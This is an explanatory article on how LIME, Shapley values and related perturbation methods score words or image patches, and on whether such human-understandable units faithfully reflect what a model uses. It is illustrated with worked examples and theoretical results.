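# Explaining AI models by removing words or image patches: whether human-understandable units reflect what the model uses

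## How explanations by removing words or image patches work

A perturbation explanation accounts for one output of a machine-learning model by scoring pieces of the input, such as the words of a review or patches of a photograph. To compute the scores, a program deletes some of the words or paints over some of the patches, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Anyone who can send the model inputs and read its outputs can use LIME, because it needs no access to the model's internals. The resulting explanation is in terms that a person recognises, though the model may not have relied on those same words or patches.

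### Units

A model receives images and text as numbers. An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, so a picture 300 pixels square is 270,000 numbers, none of which means anything to a viewer on its own. A text model turns each token (the unit of text it takes as input, often a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) lists the meaning of each position in an embedding among the mysteries of neural networks. An explanation such as "position 212 of the third embedding contributed 0.3" would mean nothing to a reader even if it were true.

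LIME therefore explains the output in terms of units, which are human-understandable pieces of the input that the method keeps or removes as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues call them interpretable components, and want people to be able to understand them whatever features the model itself computes with. For text, a unit is usually a distinct word. If "good" appears ten times in a review, LIME's software treats all ten as one unit and deletes them together.

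For images, the usual unit is a superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels of similar colour. A segmentation algorithm draws the patches, which may not follow the outlines of objects. In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) warn that automatically drawn patches may not correspond to anything meaningful to a person. They say that asking the user to draw them usually works better.

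Tables are the easy case because their columns, such as "age" or "sugar content", are already readable. By default, LIME still cuts numerical columns into ranges, so each unit becomes a yes-or-no fact. In an example from *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019), a value of 4 becomes the unit "between 2 and 7", and the score indicates whether being in that range pushed the output up or down. With large language models, the units can be much bigger than words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME to prompts of roughly 15 to 24 sentences and removes whole sentences.

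### LIME on one sentence

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses a spam filter for YouTube comments as an example. The filter, a deep decision tree, gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99.

LIME first splits the comment into d units, here seven, counting the smiley as one. It writes the original as a vector of seven ones. Then it draws random vectors of zeros and ones, in which a zero means "remove this unit". In the standard software, according to Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the program picks how many words to remove, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then picks at random which ones. It rebuilds a comment from each vector, sends it to the model and notes the output. Five of the copies in Molnar's example look like this:

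| Vector | Rebuilt comment | Spam probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 | For Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 | Christmas Song visit my ;) | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 | For visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 1 0 1 1 1 1 1 | For Song visit my channel! ;) | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 | Christmas Song visit ;) | 0.17 | 0.62 |

The last column shows each copy's weight in the next step. Copies closer to the original get more weight. The weights in the table follow the default formula in LIME's software, which the next part gives. Molnar uses a simpler weight, the share of words that remain.

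LIME now fits a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex model's outputs from the zeros and ones. The surrogate is usually linear, meaning that its output is a constant plus a coefficient for each unit present. Here the formula "0.17, plus 0.82 if 'channel!' is present" matches all five rows. Other linear formulas also match, because five rows are too few to determine seven coefficients and a constant. LIME chooses among them by favoring few non-zero coefficients, then shows the user the units with the largest ones. In Molnar's own run, "channel!" also has the only non-zero coefficient.

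A real run draws far more copies, 5,000 by default for text. Seven words allow only 128 different vectors, so most of them would appear many times. A review with 40 distinct words allows about a trillion, so 5,000 copies cover only a tiny fraction of them.

### The objective

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{z\in Z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(h(z))-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g).$$

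Here $x$ is the input to explain and $f$ is the complex model. For a classifier, $f$ returns the probability of one class, so each class needs its own explanation. $Z$ is the set of random 0/1 vectors, and $z$ is one of them. The function $h$ turns a vector back into a real input by deleting words or covering patches. $G$ is the family of permitted surrogates. Linear surrogates have the form $g(z)=w_0+w_1z_1+\dots+w_dz_d$, and the coefficients $w_1,\dots,w_d$ are the scores shown to the user. The squared term is the surrogate's error on one copy.

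Ribeiro and colleagues define the closeness weight $\pi_x(z)$ as $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance between the copy and the original and $\sigma$ is a width the user chooses. For text, the software computes $D$ as the cosine distance between the 0/1 vectors, so the weight depends only on how many units are missing, not on which ones. When $s$ of $d$ units are missing, $D=1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$. At the default width, a copy of the spam comment that lacks one word has weight 0.96, and a copy that lacks six has weight 0.05. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width.

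$\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. In the original paper, it is infinite if the surrogate has more than $K$ non-zero coefficients and zero otherwise, which caps the explanation at $K$ units. Solving that problem exactly takes too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the solution by selecting $K$ units with Lasso, a regression that forces weak coefficients to zero, and then fitting their coefficients by least squares.

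Because the surrogate is linear, each unit adds the same amount whatever else is present. The surrogate therefore cannot represent an interaction, where the combined effect of two or more units differs from the sum of their separate effects. In a film review, for example, "not" can reverse the meaning of "good".

### LIME on one photograph

The procedure for images differs only in how units are removed. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a shorter introduction for practitioners, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explain why Google's Inception network labels a picture "tree frog". They divide the picture into superpixels and make copies with some of these turned grey. They record the network's probability for "tree frog" on each copy and fit a weighted linear surrogate to the results. The explanation shows the superpixels with the highest positive coefficients and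 greys out the rest of the picture. The visible part is mostly the frog's face.

*What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes LIME's default procedure for images. The quickshift algorithm groups pixels by position and colour into superpixels; one of the paper's illustrations has 72. LIME then makes 1,000 copies of the image. In each copy, it switches off each superpixel independently with probability one half, filling those switched off with their own average colour. Users generally look at the top five positive superpixels.

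Because a coin flip decides whether each superpixel is removed, nearly every copy of an image with 72 superpixels loses between 24 and 48 of them. The closeness weights still favour the less damaged copies, but practically none of the copies are missing only two or three patches. The "local" in LIME's name therefore refers to pictures with about half their patches missing.

The removal method determines what takes the place of a removed unit, which can be nothing, a special mask token, a solid colour, a blur, or content that another model generates. Text classifiers generally accept a shorter sentence, so a word can simply be deleted. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, and Sokol and Flach point out that "removing" a patch from a picture has no clear definition, so the patch must be replaced with something. The choice of replacement can change the scores.

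### Related methods

The simplest alternative is to remove one unit at a time and score it by how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) does this by moving a grey square across a photograph. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces KernelSHAP, which keeps LIME's linear surrogate but weights the altered copies of the input differently, so that the coefficients become Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) dims the image with thousands of random soft-edged masks instead of using superpixels, and scores each pixel by the model's average output when that pixel stays visible.

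Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fit 26 methods into one scheme, which defines each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines and how it summarises each feature's influence. Each of these choices affects the explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every score of this type depends on the method's assumptions, and want researchers to report those assumptions along with the scores.

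### Fit, and what makes an explanation faithful

Fit, which much of the literature calls local fidelity, is how closely the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on the perturbed copies. Researchers often measure it with R squared, which is 1 for an exact match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always guessing the average output. The one-word formula for the spam comment has a fit of 1 on the five copies in the table.

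An explanation can fit well or look convincing without being a good explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize papers on explanation for often conflating different qualities. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, which for a list of scored units means that the list correctly reports what the output depends on. They also mention readability. An explanation is readable if a person can understand what it states, whether or not it is true.

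An explanation can be unreadable because of how it is displayed. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, show that standard plotting software draws LIME's output for Urdu and Arabic with the letters reversed and disconnected. Redrawing the labels corrects the text without changing any scores.

A more worrying failure is an explanation that is convincing but wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues note that superpixels cannot explain a model that calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. Suppose the model's "retro" score is the share of the picture that is sepia, and the picture is a sepia photograph of an old car that fills the largest superpixels. Painting a superpixel grey lowers the score by that superpixel's share of the area. LIME's coefficients then equal these shares, the surrogate fits perfectly, and the five highlighted patches show the car's bonnet and doors.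 A viewer would probably conclude that the model recognised an old car, but the model would give a sepia photograph of a laptop the same score.

The car map is accurate if it is read only as a record of how much the output falls when those patches are greyed. But a viewer will remember what it implies about the car, which is wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces much of the conflict between formal tests of faithfulness to this question of what an explanation asserts about the model. Each test has to settle the question, because the general idea of faithfulness leaves it open.

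Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not whether it reflects how the model works (its faithfulness), because someone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not explain how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so they call for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Nobody can check an explanation directly against the model's decision process, because that process cannot be observed. *Enhancing Understanding of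 Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes how researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions, whose results can differ between tasks and models.

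## The argument for explaining a model in human-understandable units

The designers of LIME knew that its explanations use terms that the model itself may not use, and they counted this as an advantage. They gave their reasons in the LIME paper and more fully in a position paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). Put as numbered steps, the argument runs:

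1. A reader can follow an explanation only if it has few components and they are familiar.
2. The components need not be the features that the model computes with.
3. Near one input, a simple function of the components can match the model's output, even if no simple function matches it on every input.
4. Therefore people can explain any model this way, and can compare rival models in the same terms.

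The usual alternative was to train only models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this sacrificed too much accuracy. The vocabulary alone is too large for a short list of rules to judge the sentiment of a sentence, for instance.

### Few, familiar components

A linear model with thousands of weights is hard to understand even though anyone can look up each weight. People differ in how many components they can handle. The position paper cites one case in which 41 rules overwhelmed a user and another in which a user worked through 29,050. Covert and colleagues point to psychological research in which people report being more satisfied with explanations that cite fewer causes.

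These arguments concern how easily readers understand an explanation, so showing that it is true of the model requires separate evidence. If a review classifier draws about equally on forty words, for example, a list of six is easy to read but omits most of what the output depends on.

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) treat explanations in general as statistics, meaning a few numbers that summarise a complicated function the way a mean summarises a dataset. A program can compute such numbers for any function, so researchers must still establish whether they are faithful or useful.

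### A vocabulary other than the model's own

The position paper illustrates the second step with the sentence "This is not bad." and two sentiment classifiers. One is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word. The other is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, trained on sentence embeddings. LIME explains both with a bar chart of words, so an explanation can use different units from the model's.

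Words or patches cannot describe every model. The LIME paper gives the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Every patch that stays visible keeps its sepia tone, so no formula in LIME's zeros and ones, however complex, can include a term for "the picture is sepia". Someone who already suspected that tone mattered could recolour the photograph or add tone as a unit, but the default patches give no reason to suspect it.

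Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, doubt that familiar terms are adequate for explaining AI models, even in principle. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised expert players, and people still do not understand the general idea behind it. They propose coining new words for such machine concepts.

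Their paper assumes from the start that people and machines have different concepts, which mainly concerns what goes on inside a model. A list of scored words is a more modest claim about what the output depends on. The output can depend on the word "bad" in a particular sentence even if nothing inside the model resembles the human idea of badness. The warning applies when a reader goes further, for example by seeing a frog's face highlighted and concluding that the model recognises faces.

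The choice of units also "defines the question that the explanation answers", as Sokol and Flach put it. The chart for the LSTM uses single words as units, so it has to split the contribution of "not bad" between "not" and "bad". If the phrase were one unit, the chart would show how much it contributed as a whole.

Few users choose units to suit a particular question. Most accept the software's defaults, which typically split text at spaces, pictures along edges and numerical columns at quantiles. Each default relies on assumptions that the reader does not see. Treating a text as a bag of single words ignores their order. Covering patches with a solid colour assumes that the colour itself does not affect the model's output. Sokol and Flach also tested this assumption by experiment.

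Sokol and Flach's analysis of tables shows that default units can hide a column's effect on the model's output. With the unit "between 2 and 7", values of 1 and 9 both count as "outside the range". If the output is high for 1, low for 9 and middling in between, the two effects can cancel, and the column may score near zero even though the output depends heavily on it. They recommend fitting a decision tree to the model's predictions and using its cut points to define the units, so that the boundaries fall where the output changes.

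### A simple match near one input

The third step resembles the fact from calculus that a smooth curve looks straight if one zooms in far enough. But the smallest change LIME can make to a text or picture is to remove one whole unit, which limits how far one can zoom in.

In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood for a classifier trained on a table of wines. LIME gave its usual scores at the default width of 0.75, but every score was zero at a width of 0.1. LIME draws its copies without regard to the width, so at 0.1 nearly all the weight fell on the original wine and the surrogate had practically one point to fit. A very large width of 100 changed the ranking of the features. For the two wines whose fit they plotted, the surrogate never accounted for more than about 60% of the variation in the model's output.

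Similarly, at a tenth of the default width, a copy of the spam comment missing one word would have a weight of about 0.01, compared with 1 for the original, and a copy missing two words would have almost no weight.

As a remedy, Gaudel and colleagues propose fading units slightly instead of removing them. As the fading becomes slighter, the scores approach the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each unit. This is possible for images because a patch can be made a little darker. A word is either present or missing, and Gaudel and colleagues say that their method cannot be defined for text. The texts "near" an input therefore have to be versions with some words missing, and only a test on each input can show whether a simple function matches the model on those versions.

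"This is not bad." shows how the match can fail. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if "not" and "bad" are both present and 0 otherwise. If the four combinations have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is

$$g(z)=-0.25+0.5\,z_{\text{not}}+0.5\,z_{\text{bad}}.$$

Each word gets a score of 0.5, yet deleting either one lowers the output by the full 1, and then deleting the other changes nothing. The actual LSTM explanation similarly gives both words positive weight, although, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, only the two together make the prediction positive.

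The LIME paper acknowledges that a strongly non-linear model may have no faithful linear explanation, even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the explanation fits the model on the perturbed copies and showing the user that estimate. They add that software could use it to choose among kinds of surrogate, but leave that for later work. The estimate would help in the two-word example, where the user could see from the R squared of 0.67 that the formula misses something.

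Reporting the surrogate's fit would not help with the sepia photograph, where the user would see an R squared of 1 beside a map of a car. A low R squared can indicate that the surrogate is too simple, but the units can still be wrong when R squared is high.

### Any model, in the same terms

LIME can compute scores for any model, but this doesn't show that it can explain any model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) test a version of this stronger claim mathematically for tabular data in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could label other inputs more than the prediction alone does.

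A user who knows only that a model is differentiable can't infer anything definite about its other predictions from its output and gradient at one point. Another differentiable function can have the same output and gradient there but behave quite differently a short distance away. Günther and colleagues prove this, and a similar result for SHAP values when the model may be a decision tree of any depth. Gradients and SHAP values both become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that the tree is shallow.

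The proofs do not cover words or image patches, and a score can still be correct for the input at hand. But people usually want an explanation so they can predict how the model will behave on other inputs, and if the model is arbitrarily complex, they would need to know something about it beyond the scores.

The promise that people can compare models is better founded. A company that replaces a rule-based model with a neural network can keep the same kind of chart, and its staff need no retraining. But the same chart can mean different things for different models. For the logistic regression, the words are the model's own features and each contributes its own weight, whereas for the LSTM, two positive bars represent one joint effect. Comparing models also requires keeping the explanation method fixed. Bordt and colleagues observe that different methods for finding the "important" features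 often give very different answers, so the methods cannot all be formalising the same idea of importance.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against explaining black-box models used for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because an explanation that agreed completely with the model would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

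She also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still mislead. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, fitted a linear model to COMPAS, with race as one of the inputs, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. The patch map of the car in the sepia photograph is misleading in the same way. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls such an explanation "how-possibly", because it gives one way the model might work.

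Rudin wants people to use interpretable models instead. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. She accepts that some high-stakes problem might require a black box, but says she has not encountered one.

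Rudin's case is strong where such a list exists. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that law or ethics may require exact explanations, and that a readable model with a few well-chosen features is sometimes just as accurate. The two sides disagree about text, images and sound, where Rudin believes designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

Recent work on language models partly supports Rudin's position. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that build readable parts into the model. Some of these lose accuracy because their fixed list of concepts leaves out useful information, and researchers have tried others only on fairly small models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to route much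 of its computation through labelled concepts. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Replacing a model with an interpretable one is more realistic than it was in 2016, but it doesn't explain why the existing model turned down an applicant's loan.

For such cases, the better reply to Rudin is that an explanation need not copy the model. Covert and colleagues compare removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one takes away one circumstance, keeps the others and sees whether the outcome changes. People using this method are asking a narrow causal question about the model, which they can answer correctly without reproducing it. In the table of altered spam comments, the spam probability is high exactly when "channel!" is present, and that is true however the filter works internally.

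Rudin's point about race still applies if features are removed carelessly. Some methods "remove" a feature by averaging over the values that are likely given the other features. Covert and colleagues warn that this can make a feature appear important even if the model never uses it, because the feature is correlated with one the model does use.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends these explanations on practical grounds. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. A doctor who can predict how an output would change with the patient's data has some causal understanding of the system, even without knowing its internal reasoning. By this standard, an explanation does not have to reproduce the system's reasoning, but it must correctly describe how changes in the data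 affect the output. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise recommends refining and validating these explanations rather than abandoning them.

### Three conditions

For a list of scored words or patches to be faithful, three things must be true, and evidence has to test each of them:

1. **The units can express what the model uses.** Patches fail this condition when the model responds to sepia tone.
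2. **Removal is a fair intervention.** The output should change because the unit's content is gone, and not because of what replaced it. A grey patch could itself look like evidence for some class. Steerling-8B avoids part of this problem because Madsen and colleagues trained it on texts with masked tokens, so a mask is a familiar input to it.
3. **The scores summarise the effects of removal correctly.** Scores of 0.5 each for "not" and "bad" fail this condition, even though the words are suitable units and deleting them is harmless.

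## What the scores measure, according to theory

Mathematics can help determine whether scores correctly summarise the effects of removal. Anyone who knows a model's output on every perturbed copy of an input can calculate each method's scores and compare them with those outputs. This is possible for a two-word text, which has only four copies, but a long text has too many.

### Two words, four texts

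A hypothetical sentiment model outputs the probability that a text is positive. It gives 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.8 for "not bad". The task is to score how much each word contributes to the 0.8.

The simplest method removes one word at a time. Deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers the output from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.7. Deleting "bad" instead lowers the output to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.4. The scores add up to 1.1, although deleting both words lowers the output by only 0.3.

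A linear surrogate gives other numbers. If the four texts count equally, with no closeness weights, a word's least-squares coefficient is the average output of the two texts that contain it minus the average of the two that do not:

$$w_{\text{not}}=\frac{0.4+0.8}{2}-\frac{0.5+0.1}{2}=0.3,\qquad w_{\text{bad}}=\frac{0.1+0.8}{2}-\frac{0.5+0.4}{2}=0.$$

The constant is also 0.3, so the surrogate predicts 0.6 for the two texts with "not" and 0.3 for the two without. Each prediction is off by 0.2, and the four squared errors add up to 0.16. The squared distances of the outputs from their mean of 0.45 add up to 0.25. R squared is therefore 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36.

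So "bad" scores 0.4 by one method and 0 by the other, and neither calculation contains a mistake. An exact formula for the model shows where the difference comes from:

$$f=0.5-0.1\,z_{\text{not}}-0.4\,z_{\text{bad}}+0.8\,z_{\text{not}}z_{\text{bad}}.$$

The last coefficient is the interaction, 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8. Each word lowers the output on its own, but the pair raises it. A list with one score per word has no separate place for the interaction, and methods differ in how much of it they add to each word's own effect:

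| Score | "not" | "bad" | Share of the interaction added to each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of adding the word to an empty text | −0.1 | −0.4 | None |
| Coefficient of the unweighted surrogate | 0.3 | 0 | Half |
| Effect of removing the word from "not bad" | 0.7 | 0.4 | All |

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) calls these types of score pure, partial and full effects. The full effect measures what happens when one word is removed from "not bad". In this example, the partial effect is the average of the other two and does not describe any single deletion.

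If "not bad" is treated as one unit, its score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and R squared rises from 0.36 to 1. The fit is perfect only because LIME now makes just two texts, the full one and the empty one, and a straight line passes through any two points. The outputs of 0.4 and 0.1, which the first surrogate got wrong, are no longer included in the fit. Treating a whole novel as one unit would also give a perfect fit. A higher R squared after regrouping is therefore weak evidence that the new units are closer to what the model uses.

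### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. To apply the idea to an explanation, treat the units as players, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the units in the set $S$ are present, minus its output when none are. With $n$ units in all, making up the set $P$, the Shapley value of unit $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

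The fraction is the probability that exactly the units in $S$ come before unit $i$ in a random order. The formula therefore gives the average change in the output when unit $i$ returns, if all the units are removed and then put back one at a time in random order. With two words, there are two possible orders. When "not" returns first, the output changes from 0.5 to 0.4, and when it returns second, from 0.1 to 0.8. The average of these changes, −0.1 and 0.7, is 0.3. For "bad", the changes are −0.4 and 0.4, so the average is 0.

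These Shapley values match the surrogate's numbers, but a match is guaranteed only with one or two units. With more units, an unweighted surrogate gives a different average, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value. KernelSHAP therefore needs its special weights.

*TopoSHAP* (2026) lists the four properties that only the Shapley value has together:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the total change, here 0.3.
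- **Symmetry.** Two units that always have the same effect get the same score.
- **Null player.** A unit that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity.** The scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

These properties are largely why Shapley values are popular in machine learning. They also force the interaction to be split equally. Linearity lets one score the 0.8 term separately, and symmetry gives each word half of it, so "bad" scores −0.4 + 0.4 = 0. A word that does nothing must score zero, but so can a word like "bad" that changes the output by 0.4 in either direction, depending on what else is in the text. A zero score therefore doesn't show that a word is a null player.

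The scores also depend on the removal method, because it determines $v$. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) uses the common method of replacing absent features with fixed baseline values. Changing the baseline defines a different game with its own Shapley values, which satisfy the four properties equally well.

### Where LIME's scores settle

LIME makes its copies at random, so two runs on the same input give slightly different scores. Garreau and Mardaoui proved for images, and Mardaoui and Garreau for text, that as the number of copies grows, the scores converge with high probability to fixed values that depend only on the model, the input and LIME's settings. Both proofs cover the default software without the optional step that selects a few units, and they leave out a small penalty on large coefficients.

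The limit has a simple form when the closeness weights are so wide that every copy counts equally. For images, patch $j$ then gets

$$\beta_j=2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the model's average output over the random copies and $\mathbb{E}[f\mid z_j=1]$ is its average over the copies that keep patch $j$. This follows from the textbook formula for a regression coefficient when the units come and go independently: the covariance of $z_j$ and $f$, divided by the variance of $z_j$. Each patch is present with probability one half, so the covariance is half the difference in brackets and the variance is a quarter. In the invented example, the average output is 0.6 with "not" and 0.45 overall, and twice the difference is again 0.3.

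The score is the model's average output with the patch minus its average output without it, across versions of the photograph that are missing about half of the other patches. It may not resemble the effect of removing only that patch from the intact photograph.

The text version differs because LIME removes every number of words equally often, so a copy that still contains one given word tends to be a longer copy. In a long text, such a copy contains about two thirds of the other words on average, compared with half for copies in general. Comparing copies that have word $j$ with all copies would give the word credit for the company it keeps. In the text limit, the comparison is instead with copies that contain other words. Apart from a constant factor and errors of order $1/d$, the score is

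$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid w_j\text{ present}]-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}[f\mid w_k\text{ present}].$$

#### How many copies

The number of copies that guarantees a given precision grows in proportion to $d^7e^{4/\nu^2}$ for images and, when high precision is required, $d^9e^{10/\nu^2}$ for text, apart from a logarithmic factor. Here $d$ is the number of units and $\nu=\sigma/\sqrt2$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the closeness weights. Doubling the number of patches multiplies the number of copies by at least 128, and doubling the number of words by at least 512. At the default $\nu=0.25$, the exponential factors alone are about $10^{28}$ for images and $10^{69}$ for text, so no computer could finish a run large enough for the guarantees to apply.

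In practice, LIME's scores are much steadier than the guarantees imply. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on a handwritten digit with 1,000 copies, and Mardaoui and Garreau ran it 100 times on a restaurant review with 5,000. The scores clustered around the predicted limits. LIME may need far fewer copies than the enormous numbers the proofs require, but no theorem shows how many are enough for a long document.

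#### Sums of models

LIME's limit, like the Shapley value, is linear in the model. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its scores are the averages of the trees' scores. One can therefore analyze a sum of simple models by explaining each one and adding up the results.

It also means that different models can have identical scores. Adding a function that scores zero on every unit changes a model's outputs but not the explanation. In the invented example, a model that ignores "bad" and outputs 0.3, plus another 0.3 when "not" is present, has the same coefficients as the original.

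#### Linear text models

Mardaoui and Garreau also worked out LIME's scores for linear models of text. These models often represent each word by its TF-IDF value, which is high if the word is frequent in the document and rare in other documents. The model multiplies this value by a coefficient learned for the word, and LIME's score is about 1.36 times that product. The factor is above 1 because the software rescales the TF-IDF values so that their squares add up to 1, so deleting some words makes the values of the rest larger.

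The derivation assumes wide weights and a document in which no word dominates. Even so, its result closely matched 100 runs at the default width on a document with 29 distinct words. For this class of models, the scores rank words correctly, with a word scoring high when its own term in the model's sum is large.

#### A sign that depends on the width

In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" has a negative score when the width $\nu$ is about 0.1 and a positive score when it is above 0.2. The width is a setting of the explanation, so the model is the same in both cases.

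This can happen in the invented model if the empty text has an output of 0.6 instead of 0.5. With equal weights, "bad" then scores −0.05, the average of −0.5 and 0.4. As the width shrinks, the empty text gets less weight relative to the texts that lack only one word. The coefficient rises through zero and approaches 0.4, the drop in output from removing "bad" from the full text. Both signs describe real effects, since "bad" lowers the output of an empty text and raises the output of "not", but the default width determines which one the user sees.

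### Dilution across patches

Suppose a detector outputs 1 if a certain shape is visible in full and 0 otherwise, and the segmentation algorithm has cut the shape into $p$ superpixels. Covering any of them hides part of the shape. A random copy keeps all $p$ with probability $1/2^p$, so this is the detector's average output. Among copies that keep patch $j$, only the other $p-1$ patches are left to chance, and the average is $1/2^{p-1}$. The limit formula then gives

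$$\beta_j=2\left(\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}-\frac{1}{2^{p}}\right)=\frac{1}{2^{p-1}}.$$

A patch that contains the whole shape scores 1. If the shape spans four patches, each scores 1/8.

| Patches needed | Removing one at a time | LIME with wide weights | Shapley value | R squared of LIME's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/512 | 1/10 | 0.01 |

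Garreau and Mardaoui describe this as dividing the importance evenly among the relevant patches, which they consider sensible because the irrelevant patches get zero. But the total also shrinks. Four scores of 1/8 add up to 1/2, although covering the four patches lowers the output by 1.

The ranking can also be distorted. Suppose a model adds 0.8 times a four-patch detector to 0.2 times a one-patch detector. By linearity, the four patches score 0.1 each and the single patch scores 0.2. LIME ranks the single patch first, although covering it lowers the output by only 0.2 and covering any of the other four lowers it by 0.8. The halving occurs even if only a small part of the shape crosses into a second patch, so a small shift in the segmentation can change the scores. Experimenters have measured this effect.

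With ten patches, sampling is also a problem, because only one random copy in 1,024 keeps all ten, so a default run of 1,000 contains about one such copy. Real classifiers rarely need every patch, and half a frog's face may still get half the usual probability. Dilution is less severe when the output falls more gradually as patches are removed. The R squared column helps users spot the problem, since a fit of 0.27 or 0.01 means that the scores leave out most of the variation in the model's output.

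Dilution is milder in text because copies with few deletions are more common. When the model needs $p$ words together, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give each word a score of about $6/((p+1)(p+2))$ in a long text with wide weights, which is 1/2 for two words and 1/5 for four.

#### All needed, or any one enough

The opposite kind of model outputs 1 if at least one of $p$ patches is visible, such as a dog detector applied to a photograph of four dogs. Its average output is $1-1/2^p$, which rises to 1 when patch $j$ is present. Twice the difference is $1/2^{p-1}$, the same score as in the table. Shapley values are also the same for both models, at $1/p$. A map with four patches at 1/8 could therefore mean that the model needs all four patches or that any one would do. Removing one patch at a time distinguishes the two cases, since it changes the output by 1 in the first and by 0 in the second,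 but the zeros would wrongly suggest that none of the four dogs matters.

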